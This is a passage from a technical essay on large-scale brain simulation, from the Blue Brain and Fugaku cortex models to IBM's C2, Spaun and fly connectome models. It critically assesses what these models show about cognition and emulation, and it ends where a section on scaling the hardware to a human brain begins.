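The remaining step is to decide which neurons connect. Nobody has mapped the connections of a whole region of rat cortex, so the project infers them from the neurons' shapes. With all the cells in place, a program finds the points where an axon comes close enough to a dendrite for a synapse to form. There are far too many such points, because an axon passes many dendrites without contacting them. The program removes candidates until the rest agree with measurements of the density of boutons, the small swellings on an axon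 where synapses form, and of the number of synapses one neuron usually makes on another.

Overlap works only for neighbouring neurons. For longer connections, the project used data on which regions send axons to which and in which layers those axons end.

The result is much closer to real anatomy than IBM's random groups. Nearby neurons connect more often than distant ones, and a cell with dendrites in several layers receives input from each. But it is one possible wiring diagram that fits the averages, rather than that of a particular rat.

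### A silent network

The first simulations of the larger model produced no activity. Isbister and colleagues estimate that the model's neurons are missing about two synapses for every one they have, because those inputs would come from parts of the brain that the model leaves out. In the seven-column block they used for most experiments, about seven synapses are missing for every one present.

They replaced the missing input with a fluctuating conductance at each cell body:

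dg/dt = −(g − g₀)/τ + √D·χ(t)

Here g is the injected conductance and g₀ is its average. The first term pulls g back towards the average with time constant τ. The second term adds random noise χ(t), and D sets the size of that noise. Each neuron receives its own independent noise, so the injected input carries no information and does not make neurons fire together.

The project divided the neurons into nine populations, by layer and by whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. One parameter per population set its average input, and a tenth set the ratio of input fluctuations to average input for all nine. Isbister and colleagues fitted only these ten parameters to network activity. They kept the channel densities and synapse strengths from earlier tests on single cells and pairs of cells.

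The project tried target firing rates from 10 to 100 per cent of those recorded in rats, because electrodes tend to pick up the larger and more active neurons, which makes recorded averages too high by an unknown factor. It first measured how disconnected neurons responded to different amounts of input, then connected them and adjusted the input to account for their effects on one another. Five rounds of ten simulations, each covering 6.5 seconds of activity, were enough. With the target at 30 per cent of the recorded rates, the average firing rate in every layer was just below 1 Hz.

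Most of the runs were short. The longest that Isbister and colleagues describe in detail lasted 40 or 50 seconds, though *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) mentions ten minutes of activity in a detailed model of the same part of the rat cortex.

An earlier model of mouse visual cortex from the Allen Institute in Seattle handled both problems differently. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, a ring of 179,000 point neurons surrounded a column of about 52,000 detailed neurons, so that cells at the edge still had neighbours. Its builders also adjusted the connections within the network until the firing rates were right. The Blue Brain Project left the synapses alone, which made it harder for a wrong model to produce the right rates. But using nine adjustable inputs to match nine firing rates still leaves a lot of freedom, so the network's response to a disturbance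 is a better test.

### Five experiments and one set of parameters

Markram and colleagues wrote in 2015 that their circuit reproduced a range of experiments "without parameter tuning". Isbister and colleagues made a similar claim for the new model and recreated five laboratory experiments to support it, but they used two of the five to choose the settings.

In one of the two experiments, researchers flicked a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat, and in the other, awake mice touched something with a whisker. The model omits the whisker area, but that area has the best data and the project treated it as representative. The simulations replayed spike times recorded in the thalamus into 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the fibres that reach the central column. Of 72 combinations of settings, 21 passed a test of whether the response in each layer started and faded at about the right time. The test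 allowed responses to start up to 10 milliseconds late.

The project then chose one combination of settings and kept it for the other three experiments.

One of these experiments examined how signals travel between layers. Experimenters had made excitatory neurons in layer 4 of the mouse cortex sensitive to light (a technique called optogenetics), then silenced them with light while moving a whisker. This reduced the voltage response in layers 2 and 3, and simulating it in the model had the same effect. Isbister and colleagues then removed only the model's direct connections from layer 4 to the excitatory cells above it, which is not possible in a living mouse. The response fell by almost the same amount, which suggests that layer 4 excites those cells directly rather than through inhibitory neurons. Experiments like this are a good reason to build a detailed model, because the same intervention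 in a network of random groups would not correspond to anything in an animal.

In another experiment, researchers had activated inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex and measured how responses to contrast changed. The model has no visual cortex, so the project stimulated its touch cortex with a moving pattern of thalamic activity in place of moving stripes. Activating parvalbumin neurons, a common inhibitory type, weakened the contrast responses of excitatory cells, as it had in mice. But somatostatin neurons, another inhibitory type, had no reliable contrast responses in the model, although some did in the mice. The project had kept the network's parameters fixed but fitted the stimulus to the experiment, running 45 simulations to find an input that gave realistic responses.

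The last experiment tested how well inhibitory neurons pick up a signal from excitatory ones. In slices of mouse cortex, stimulating ten excitatory cells had been enough. In the model, stimulating ten had almost no detectable effect, and the clear results came with 1,000. Isbister and colleagues had expected to need more, because a living brain has less reliable synapses and more background noise than a slice. They reasonably present the larger number as a prediction, but until someone repeats the experiment in a living animal, it could equally be an error in the model.

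These results came from a single column or from seven columns with about 210,000 neurons, not from the full model of 4.2 million. When the project ran the full model with the same injected input, activity was stable for target firing rates up to 25 per cent of the recorded rates. At 30 per cent, the setting used in all three experiments, all the neurons fired together in bursts. Isbister and colleagues read this as a prediction that the real region cannot sustain higher rates. A simpler explanation is that the calibration did not carry over completely, since the longer connections gave each neuron 45 per cent more synapses.

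At lower rates, activity in the full model spread to distant areas, which cannot happen in a single column. A stimulus to the forelimb area produced a local response much like the one in the seven-column block, followed 60 to 100 milliseconds later by weaker responses in distant areas strongly connected to it.

### Is overlap enough?

The main objection to inferred wiring is that closeness only makes a synapse possible. Whether one forms may depend on the two cells' types, their surface molecules, or the animal's experience, and neuron shapes contain little of this information. The method would give the same connection statistics for two rats that had identical cell shapes but had learned different things.

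Part of the project's answer is that the shapes of neurons strongly constrain their wiring, as Michael Reimann, a senior author of the large model, explains in *The structure-function relationship in cortical networks* (The Transmitter, 2026). For example, an axon that never enters layer 1 cannot contact a dendrite there. Such exclusions already rule out most of the conceivable wiring diagrams.

Electron microscopy of mouse visual cortex has shown that parvalbumin neurons concentrate their synapses on and around the cell bodies of their targets. VIP neurons, another inhibitory type, mainly contact other inhibitory cells. Isbister and colleagues acknowledge that a program cannot reproduce these rules if it prunes overlaps between neurons without regard to cell type.

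So they built a second version of the wiring that follows the rules and compared it with the first. They first had to recalibrate the synapses and the injected input, because inhibitory cells now inhibited one another more strongly. With the new wiring, responses to a whisker stimulus were stronger in layers 2 and 3, slightly weaker in layers 5 and 6, and later in every layer.

The comparison is useful, but it also strengthens the objection. After recalibration, both versions matched the same target firing rates, so matching those rates does not show that the wiring is right. The responses to stimuli did depend on the wiring, and the five experiments used the older version. The new rules also cover only inhibitory neurons. Most synapses in the cortex are between excitatory neurons, and for those the model still relies on overlap.

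The project kept the older wiring as its standard because the mouse data conflicted with its rat data, for instance on the number of synapses per connection. A modeller who works on mice from the start can avoid that conflict.

### The whole mouse cortex on Fugaku

Tadashi Yamazaki at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and Anton Arkhipov at the Allen Institute led the team that simulated a whole mouse cortex in 2025. The model has 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the biological data came from two public collections. The Allen Cell Types Database supplies the model neurons, and the Allen Connectivity Atlas describes how regions connect.

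The full model has more than 170 times as many detailed neurons as the Allen Institute's visual cortex column. It has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, close to the 3,100 in the Blue Brain Project's rat model. The similarity is a little misleading because the rat model covers only a small part of the brain, and most of its missing synapses belong to axons from outside that part. The mouse model already includes the rest of the cortex, but its neurons still have perhaps a third of the synapses that anatomists expect.

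Yamazaki's group wrote its own simulator, Neulite, for these neurons. It is a small C program that can run on anything from a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, to a supercomputer. A separate program, bionetlite, builds the network on an ordinary machine and writes it to files, so the supercomputer needs only those files and Neulite.

Feng and colleagues report that the whole-cortex run used 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes. Each node has 48 cores and handled about 62 neurons, or a little more than one per core. Computing one second of simulated activity took at most 32 seconds. Arkhipov told GeekWire that even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

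The speed comes partly from Fugaku's size and partly from how well this kind of work divides among nodes. Each compartment exchanges current with its neighbours at every time step, but these exchanges stay inside one neuron, and so inside one node. Only spikes have to travel between nodes. If the neurons fire about once a second, the whole network produces some 9,000 spikes per millisecond, which is very little data for a machine of this kind. The team could therefore send every processor the spikes of all the others, a method that would be wasteful in a larger network of point neurons. IBM's C2, which had thousands of neurons on each processor and did very little arithmetic for each neuron, had to send messages much more selectively.

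The slowdown should depend less on the firing rate than it did in 2007, because most of the work is updating compartments, which the program has to do whether or not the neuron fires.

In a separate benchmark on up to 152,064 nodes, the team reached 7.13 petaFLOPS. (Feng and colleagues quote 7.31, apparently with two digits swapped.) That is less than 2 per cent of the 442 petaFLOPS that Fugaku reached in the TOP500 test, even though each simulated neuron required a lot of arithmetic.

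### What the perisomatic neuron leaves out

The mouse neurons are of a type that the Allen Institute calls perisomatic, meaning "around the cell body". According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, their dendrites have the shape of a real, traced neuron, their main ion channels are all around the cell body, and a short artificial axon replaces the real one.

The dendrites therefore behave much like the passive cable described earlier. They delay and weaken distant inputs but, unlike many real dendrites, cannot amplify a signal or produce local spikes. Passive compartments also need less arithmetic than compartments with a full set of channel gates, so the model requires less computation per neuron than "hundreds of compartments" suggests.

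The synapses are simpler too. Neulite supports a single type, whose conductance after a spike rises and fades as the difference of two exponentials:

g(t) ∝ e^(−t/τ₂) − e^(−t/τ₁)

The constant τ₁ sets how fast the conductance rises, and the longer constant τ₂ sets how fast it fades. The formula has no voltage term, so the model leaves out the voltage-dependent currents of NMDA receptors, which the Blue Brain Project's excitatory synapses include.

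The rat neuron in the imitation experiments became far easier to imitate once its NMDA currents were removed. The Fugaku neurons lack these currents and most of the channels in the dendrites. They may therefore be much easier to replace with simple models than their shapes suggest, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Input to the neurons is another limit. According to its documentation, Neulite accepts only constant current from outside the network, not recorded spike trains, so modellers could not have replayed a whisker stimulus through the thalamus as the Blue Brain Project did. This is consistent with the activity the Allen Institute shows from the run, which is that of a cortex at rest. Bionetlite also places each synapse at random among the positions that the connection rules allow, so its exact position on the branch has no biological meaning.

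Arkhipov said the model also lacks plasticity, neuromodulators, and a detailed representation of sensory input. He told GeekWire that filling these gaps would take far more data than exists today, and warned that a successful run does not guarantee that a model is accurate or complete.

The Allen Institute described the model less carefully in its press release, calling it a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex" and suggesting that researchers could use it to watch the damage from Alzheimer's disease spread. A model with fixed synapses might help researchers study how a seizure travels, which takes seconds. It is poorly suited to a disease in which synapses disappear over months or years, unless the modeller decides in advance which ones to remove.

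### Beside IBM's 2007 run

The two mouse-sized simulations have almost the same slowdown and differ in nearly everything else.

| | IBM, 2007 | Fugaku, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 16.4 million | 9 million |
| Synapses | 131 billion | 26 billion |
| Synapses per neuron | 8,000 | about 2,900 |
| Neuron model | Two variables, no shape | Hundreds of compartments, channels near the soma |
| Learning | STDP | None |
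| Wiring | Random groups | 86 regions, with connection rules based on mouse data |
| Outside input | Every neuron stimulated four times a second | Constant current |
| Hardware | 8,192 processors | 145,728 nodes |
| Neurons per processor or node | 2,000 | 62 |
| Computing speed of that hardware | 23 teraFLOPS (nominal) | about 405 petaFLOPS (share of the TOP500 test result) |
| Slowdown | 34 | at most 32 |

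The Fugaku hardware was nearly 18,000 times faster than IBM's, and it simulated about half as many neurons at about the same speed. The 2025 run therefore used about 30,000 times as much computing capacity for each neuron and each second of activity. This is close to the ratio in the earlier count of operations, where a 300-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needed about 28,000 times as many operations as an Izhikevich neuron. The agreement is partly luck, because synapses and communication took up most of IBM's computing time, and the perisomatic neuron has fewer active channels than the Hodgkin-Huxley neuron in that count. But it suggests that the extra hardware was used mainly to simulate detail within each neuron.

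IBM's network was more complete in its number of synapses and its ability to learn, while the Fugaku model has real regions, real cell shapes and measured electrical properties. IBM's older design would be more useful for studying learning in a large network, but a researcher comparing voltages with recordings from a mouse would need the Fugaku model.

### Moving to graphics processors

Fugaku has no graphics processors (GPUs), which give most newer supercomputers the bulk of their speed. In July 2026, Neulite's developers presented a GPU version of the software in a poster at CNS 2026, a computational neuroscience conference.

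Branching neurons are hard to simulate efficiently on a GPU. At every time step, the simulator has to solve one equation per compartment, and each equation includes the voltages of the neighbouring compartments. Because dendrites branch without forming loops, the simulator can solve the equations in two passes, from the branch tips to the soma and back, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of compartments. But it has to process the compartments along each branch in order, and a GPU is fast only when it can do many calculations at once. The new version uses a scheduling method that processes separate branches of the same neuron in parallel. It was fastest with 16 parallel threads per neuron.

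In a test with 8,192 simulated neurons on a desktop computer, the GPU version ran 16 times faster than the ordinary version. The network had random connections and about a thousandth as many neurons as the mouse cortex. It fitted on a single machine, so the test did not involve communication between nodes. The developers plan to try more realistic networks next, such as models of a cortical column.

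## What the simulated activity showed about cognition

In 2007, Ananthanarayanan and Modha of IBM's group wrote mostly about speed and memory, but they also described three kinds of activity in their simulated networks. In the damped mode, firing faded until the network was nearly silent. In the sustained mode, about 1 per cent of the neurons or fewer fired in each millisecond throughout the run. In the avalanche mode, firing spread until tens of per cent of the neurons fired within the same millisecond.

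The mode that appeared depended largely on the maximum strength excitatory synapses could reach under STDP and on the probability that a neuron would receive an outside stimulus strong enough to make it fire. When that probability was low, raising the maximum strength took a network from damping to avalanche with no steady activity in between. Ananthanarayanan and Modha tried networks with one to 16,000 synapses per neuron, and found that those with more synapses per neuron were harder to keep stable when the stimulus was rare.

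A simple calculation shows why the balance is delicate. Suppose that each spike causes σ further spikes on average. If σ is below 1, activity dies out without help, and if it is above 1, activity grows until something stops it. In a network with 8,000 synapses per neuron, σ equals 1 when an arriving spike triggers a new one only once in 8,000 times, so a slight strengthening of all the synapses can tip the network over. An outside stimulus that causes h spikes per neuron per second makes it easier to find a steady state. The firing rate r then settles where

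r = h + σr, or r = h/(1 − σ)

In the timed mouse-scale run, where the stimulus probably caused about four-fifths of the spikes, σ was about 0.2. In the run with doubled synapses, the stimulus rate and the average firing rate were both 5 Hz, so σ was close to zero. The estimate is rough because it ignores rounding and doesn't separate excitation from inhibition, but it suggests that 262 billion synapses added hardly any spikes to those the stimulus forced.

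### Rhythms at cat scale

The cat-scale network of 2009 gave IBM's researchers more to observe because it had cortical layers and a thalamus. Its overall activity rose and fell at frequencies in the alpha range (8 to 12 Hz) and the gamma range (above 30 Hz), as electrical recordings from mammals often do. The researchers had already reported time-locked groups in their rat-scale network, which are sets of neurons that fire repeatedly in the same order with the same delays.

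When the group stimulated the cat-scale network, activity travelled from the thalamus to layers 4 and 6 of the cortex, then to layers 2, 3 and 5, while spreading sideways. Different populations of neurons responded after different delays, which matched those measured in real cortex. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, also mentions alternating active and quiet periods, like those in a brain during sleep or quiet waking.

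The response delays are the best of these results because they can be compared with specific measurements. However, the network's wiring between layers came from anatomical studies of cats, and a signal will first reach the layers where thalamic axons end. The match is therefore evidence that the wiring and delays were reasonable, but it provides little evidence about what a cortex does with a signal once it arrives. In one film of the simulation, IBM's group used its company logo as the stimulus, and Modha warned viewers that the network was not learning the logo.

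### A million neurons and one extra spike

A much smaller model from the same period had similar rhythms, and its builders examined more closely how the activity started and how stable it was. Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, simulated one million neurons with tens of millions of compartments and almost half a billion synapses. Scans of a human brain gave the long-distance connections and the shape of the cortex, which they modeled at a quarter of its real width. Traced cells from a cat's visual cortex gave the local wiring, and recordings from rats gave the firing patterns of the 22 types of neuron.

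Izhikevich and Edelman first started the model with a few random spikes, but the activity died within about a second, regardless of the number of spikes or the strength of the synapses. The same happened in networks of up to 10 million neurons. They then made each synapse release transmitter at random about once per second, as real synapses do, and ran the model with STDP for 30 minutes of model time, which took 30 hours to compute. When they switched off the random releases, the network kept firing on its own because STDP had adjusted the connections so that activity could circulate.

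This was a lasting effect of past activity, and so a form of learning. But the only input had been noise, and the network had learned only to sustain its own activity.

Izhikevich and Edelman then ran the model twice from exactly the same state, adding one spike to one neuron in the frontal cortex in the second run. The total electrical activity of the two runs looked alike at first. After 400 milliseconds, on average, the two runs' totals differed by one standard deviation, and the change eventually reached every neuron. Removing a spike had the same effect, and neither the type of neuron nor its location made a clear difference. If the number of affected neurons grew exponentially from one to a million in half a second, it doubled about every 25 milliseconds.

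The researchers suggested that either individual spikes are too unstable to matter, and only statistical patterns of firing are worth studying, or every spike matters because it helps determine what the brain does next. In support of the second view, they cited experiments in which people noticed the stimulation of a single touch fibre and rats reacted to the stimulation of a single cortical neuron. Those experiments show that one cell can affect behaviour, but the cell fired many times in a trained animal that was waiting for a signal. The model had no input, so nothing from outside could make the two runs converge again. A cortex following a moving object might recover from a stray spike more easily.

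Izhikevich and Edelman's model produced more varied rhythms than IBM's. Slow delta waves of 1 to 3 Hz and alpha waves dominated the network as a whole. Local groups of inhibitory cells also produced gamma rhythms of 40 to 50 Hz, but these were out of step with one another and cancelled out over about a centimetre of cortex. The areas for movement and touch had a strong rhythm of about 20 Hz. The local wiring was the same everywhere, so Izhikevich and Edelman concluded that the differences came mainly from the long-distance connections. This finding about how a brain's layout can shape its rhythms would be hard to obtain from an animal.

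*Large scale model of the human brain* (Izhikevich, 2009) is a conference presentation of the same work. The model's shape and long-distance wiring are based on the human brain, as the title suggests, but the human brain has about 86,000 times as many neurons.

### From rhythms to cognition

Journalists readily turned results like these into claims about ability. Discover's *IBM's Billion Neuron Simulation Can Match a Cat's Brainpower* reported in 2009 that the simulation had more brainpower than a cat. (It also named BlueMatter as the simulation algorithm. BlueMatter was a separate IBM program that traced nerve tracts in brain scans, and the simulator was C2.) Written out in full, an argument from the cat-scale run to cognition might go like this:

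1. The model has about as many neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex.
2. Its activity has the rhythms of a real cortex.
3. A network with those rhythms processes information as a cortex does.
4. Therefore, the model processes information as a cat's cortex does.

The claim about size is roughly true, but the number of neurons is a poor measure of ability. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that an elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human. Size did not explain the rhythms either, since Izhikevich and Edelman found similar ones in a network with about 1/1,600 as many neurons as IBM's.

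The claim about rhythms is partly true, but the frequency bands are broad and the rhythms mostly resemble those of a brain at rest. Delta waves are typical of sleep, and alpha waves of a resting cortex. The travelling waves in Izhikevich and Edelman's model moved at about 0.1 metres per second, which matches waves in slices of cortex and in anaesthetised rats but is slower than waves in the motor cortex of monkeys. Even if rhythms reliably indicated what a network is doing, these would suggest that it was doing very little.

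The argument fails at its third step, because networks that process nothing of interest have the same rhythms. *Synaptic Plasticity Controls Sensory Responses through Frequency-Dependent Gamma Oscillation Resonance* describes a model that uses only 3,341 neurons to represent a square millimetre of visual cortex. Given random input, the model produced gamma rhythms almost whenever its excitatory and inhibitory cells were connected and the input exceeded about ten spikes per second. Gamma rhythms often arise from a loop between these two types of cell. Excitatory neurons fire and activate inhibitory neurons, which then silence the excitatory neurons for some milliseconds. When the inhibition fades, the excitatory neurons fire again. The frequency depends largely on how long each stage takes.

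A model can produce oscillations without a cortex. In *Unified thalamic model generates multiple distinct oscillations with state-dependent entrainment by stimulation*, a simulated thalamus under one chemical condition oscillated at 6.7 Hz without any input. Slightly increasing the input raised the frequency into the alpha range, and further increases raised it to 23.8 Hz and then to 31.7 Hz, in the gamma range. The individual neurons don't need a rhythm of their own either. In *Emergent Oscillations in Networks of Stochastic Spiking Neurons*, Wallace, Benayoun and colleagues (2011) used simple neurons that fired at random, each much less often than the population's rhythm, and the population still produced gamma oscillations.

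Bayes' rule gives a way to express how weak the evidence is. Let C be the hypothesis that a model processes information as a cortex does, and let R be the observation that it has cortical rhythms. Then

odds of C after observing R = odds of C before × P(R given C) / P(R given not C)

A model that worked like a cortex would very probably have these rhythms. But if most networks with excitation, inhibition and enough input have them too, observing them hardly changes the odds that the model works like a cortex. The absence of rhythms would be more informative, since it would count against the model. The response delays in the cat-scale run are better evidence than the rhythms because a network with the wrong layers would probably produce the wrong delays.

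Rhythms can accompany many kinds of processing, or almost none, but they may still be useful to a brain. For example, gamma activity may well affect how strongly neurons respond to a stimulus, and a model of that process would need to include it.

Researchers also had no direct way to test the conclusion on the IBM networks. They usually study an animal's cognition by giving it a task, such as finding its way through a maze or remembering which of two sounds led to food. The networks had no task, no body to act with, and no memory of anything they had been shown. A sleeping cat performs no tasks either, but researchers can wake it and test its abilities.

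### IBM's own expectations

IBM's group did not claim that its networks could think. Modha joked that the rat-scale simulation did not sniff cheese and the cat-scale simulation did not chase the rat, and wrote that neuroscience had no recipe for wiring up a cognitive system. The group later stated that it did not realistically expect cognitive function to emerge spontaneously from such simulations. It saw the simulator as a tool for stating theories of neural computation precisely and testing them. In 2007 Modha had already compared C2 to a linear accelerator, which physicists use to study particles.

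That aim is reasonable, though more modest than the headlines suggested. It means that the runs demonstrated a research tool. A theory of how the cortex recognises an object, for example, would still have to come from elsewhere.

The group also argued that, because neurons communicate mainly by spikes, a model that reproduced the timing of every spike in a brain, in response to any stimulus, would have to reproduce whatever the brain computes. They considered this uncontroversial as a thought experiment, but acknowledged two objections to describing the brain at the level of spikes. Some researchers think that the principles of cognition are more abstract and that spikes obscure them. Others think that no model will get the spikes right unless it also includes dendrites, ion concentrations and proteins.

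The word "any" matters in this argument because a recording of a brain's spikes would reproduce them for one stimulus without computing anything. A model that got them right for every stimulus, including new ones, would have to contain the brain's memories and change with experience as the brain does, so the condition already includes most of what one would want to prove. IBM's networks never came close to meeting that condition.

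Izhikevich and Edelman's result makes the condition even harder to meet, because a single wrong spike would soon make the model's activity diverge from the brain's. The looser standard that Sandberg and Bostrom suggest for emulation is easier to meet, but researchers then have to decide which statistical features matter, and matching the rhythms is clearly not enough.

### Spaun: tasks first

In 2012 Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo presented Spaun, a model with 2.5 million spiking point neurons. IBM's mouse-scale network had more than six times as many neurons, and its larger cat-scale network had about 640 times as many. Yet Spaun could do eight tasks. It took images of 28 by 28 pixels as input, most of them showing digits or symbols, and wrote its answers with a simulated arm.

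Spaun could copy the style of a handwritten digit, repeat a list of digits from memory, count, answer questions about the position of a digit in a list, choose between options rewarded at different rates, and complete a pattern. For example, it could write 555 after seeing 1, 11, 111, then 4, 44, 444, then 5, 55. Eliasmith's group did not rewire the model between tasks. A symbol at the start indicated which task came next, and a part of the model based on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, routed information accordingly.

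Spaun could do this because its designers had worked out in advance what each part should compute. In their method, a population of neurons represents a list of numbers, x. Each neuron i fires at a rate a_i(x), and a weighted sum of the rates recovers a function of x that the next population needs:

f(x) ≈ Σ_i a_i(x) d_i

The computer finds the weights d_i that make the error as small as possible. The strength of the synapse from neuron i to neuron j is then

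w_ij = α_j e_j · d_i

where e_j is the pattern that neuron j responds to most strongly and α_j sets how sensitive it is. The group could therefore specify a function, such as combining a digit with its position in a list, and calculate synapses that approximate it. IBM's group specified the number of synapses and a learning rule, and let the network do whatever followed.

Some of Spaun's errors also resembled people's. For example, it remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, a pattern more specific to memory than an alpha wave is. But Spaun could not learn a new kind of task on its own, and its designers calculated its detailed wiring rather than copying it from a brain. Spaun is good evidence that a few million simple neurons can support several cognitive tasks, but weaker evidence that a brain does them in the same way. It provides no evidence that a bigger network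 would do them without being designed to.

### Fly brains from measured wiring

The fruit fly offers a third approach, because researchers have mapped nearly every connection in its brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues used one such map for a 2024 model of more than 127,400 neurons and over 50 million synapses, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe in detail. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire cell. The influence of one neuron on another is

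w = s × n × W

where n is the number of synapses between them in the map and s is +1 or −1, depending on whether the sending neuron's transmitter excites or inhibits. W is the strength of a single synapse. It is the same throughout the brain and was the only number that Shiu's group had to fit.

To set W, the group activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 Hz in the model. It adjusted W until a motor neuron that helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate, then kept W fixed. The group predicted which neurons would respond to tastes or to a touch on the antenna, and the effects of silencing or activating particular cells. It compared these predictions with recordings and with real flies whose neurons it had silenced genetically or switched on with light. Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent were right. One new finding was that a type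 of taste neuron called Ir94e inhibits feeding.

The percentage would be more informative alongside the score of a simple guess, since it is easy to predict that a randomly chosen neuron has no effect on feeding. The tests also concentrated on two well-studied circuits, for feeding and grooming. Even so, they are much stronger evidence than a rhythm, because a model with the wrong wiring would probably fail them.

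Unlike the neurons in the IBM networks, those in the fly model are silent unless something stimulates them. The model therefore has no resting rhythms to compare with a fly's, but it still makes correct predictions about particular cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has yet simulated a whole fly brain with realistic spontaneous activity. The model also lacks learning, most effects of neuromodulators, and gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between some neurons.

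In another 2024 study, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues tested more directly whether the wiring matters. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, kept the measured pattern of connections, and trained the remaining values so that the network could detect movement in film clips. The T4 and T5 cell types came to respond most strongly to particular directions of movement, as they do in flies, although the training had scored only the network's overall output. When the group changed the connections, or swapped excitation and inhibition, the results got much worse.

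### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, connected a fly brain model to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has 139,255 integrate-and-fire neurons, and the virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. The model has no plasticity, so it cannot remember anything. Nexithon Technologies also credits it with 91 per cent accuracy in behaviour. Shiu's 164 predictions produced the same score, but they tested a model without a body, so the figure probably does not describe how the virtual fly moves.

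In September 2026, a new map of a male fly's whole central nervous system prompted amateurs to post videos of fly brains playing Doom or Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly. He looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it had been overtrained on one song, did not work on others, and made little use of visual input.

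*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobby project that does connect the simulated neurons to a body and feed its signals back to them. The project simulates all 166,700 neurons on the map, with a webcam for eyes and a small walking machine for legs. The machine's motion sensors send the neurons information about balance and leg position. An ordinary gaming graphics card computes 20 milliseconds of fly time in about 14 milliseconds, so the simulation runs faster than real time.

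However, much depends on the software that handles the input and output. One program calculates movement in the camera image and passes the result to T4 and T5, the cells that would compute it in a real fly. Another reduces the activity of the leg motor neurons to two speeds, one for the left side and one for the right. A fly's legs have to bend at several joints in the right order, but here the machine's mechanics handle that.

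Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and two colleagues at the University of Washington showed how misleading such an interface can be. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes how they connected the wiring diagram of a worm, *C. elegans*, to a simulated fly's body. Sensory signals from the body went into the worm's neurons, and an artificial neural network learned by trial and error to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. A worm has no legs, so the instructions for using six legs cannot be in its wiring and must have come from the trained network.

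Lifelike walking, like alpha waves, is weak evidence that a brain model is right, because a wrong model can also produce it. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model with a deliberately wrong version. If a virtual fly walks just as well with scrambled connections, its walking is not evidence about the connectome. Lappalainen's group made this kind of comparison, and the embodied demonstrations would be more convincing if their makers did too.

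### Criteria for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues propose scales for a model's internal mechanisms, such as wiring and plasticity, which end at what they call a minimal brain emulation. They also propose scales for the model's outputs. These cover the complexity of its behaviour, the traits that distinguish one individual from another, its performance in unfamiliar situations, and how long it can keep learning, from seconds to years.

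The table compares three models with the required mechanisms. The models' entries follow from their published descriptions and are not scores from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Mechanism | Minimal emulation | IBM mouse scale, 2007 | Fugaku mouse cortex, 2025 | Shiu's fly brain, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Complete, verified connectome | Random groups | Statistical rules from mouse data | Measured connectome |
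| Coverage | About the whole body | As many neurons as a cortex | Cortex | About nine-tenths of the brain |
| Cell types | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Excitatory and inhibitory | Several, from recorded cells | Mainly excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | Full, including growth and loss of connections | STDP | None | None |
| Neuron model | Compartments | Point | Compartments | Point |
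| Neuromodulation | Several interacting systems | None | None | None |
| Time resolution | Microseconds or finer | 1 millisecond | Fine enough for spikes | Fine enough for spikes |

Zanichelli and colleagues rated published models of several animals from 0 to 3 on ten scales. No model scored highly on every scale, and some features were missing from all the models. They placed work on mice at the proof-of-concept stage. Two of the five authors, Shiu and Arkhipov, helped build models of the kind being rated, so the low marks are more credible than high ones would have been.

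More detailed models score higher on the scales, although Zanichelli and colleagues say it is an open question which details a faithful emulation needs. A model could gain points for compartments that make no difference to what the network does, so the tests of output matter as much as the list of mechanisms. Zanichelli and colleagues want those tests to include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference, such as silencing a group of cells.

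Models of mouse cortex have passed some narrower tests. The Allen Institute's 2020 model of visual cortex received simulated films through a model of the thalamus, and its builders compared its responses to moving stripes with recordings from mice. The model led to predictions about the wiring, and other experiments confirmed some of them. A later study found a fault in the circuit that good firing rates had concealed: the model did not match the pattern of electric currents across the cortical layers. The researchers improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

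The best predictions of mouse neurons' activity have come from a deep neural network rather than a spiking one. Eric Wang and colleagues trained it in 2025 on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network used the films and the animal's pupil position and running speed to predict how the recorded neurons would respond to films it had not been trained on. None of the mouse-sized spiking networks has been tested against individual animals in this way. But the deep network's internal units do not correspond to a mouse's cells or synapses, so it is a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, however well it predicts.

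## Estimating the hardware for whole-brain emulation from these runs

Anyone who knows what a mouse-sized or rat-sized run needed can scale the figures up to a human brain. In the simplest form of the calculation,

C_brain = C_run × (S_brain / S_run) × L

C_run is the speed, in FLOPS, of the machine that did the run. S_run and S_brain are the numbers of synapses in the model and in the brain. L is the run's slowdown. The formula includes it because a simulation that runs L times too slowly needs a machine L times faster to run in real time.

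The result describes the hardware for an emulation only if four assumptions hold. The model must already contain all the detail that matters, the work must grow in proportion to the number of synapses, and the bigger machine must use the same share of its capacity as the smaller one did. Researchers must also know the values that go into the model, such as the wiring and the strength of each synapse, which a fast computer does not supply.

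### IBM's extrapolation from rat to human

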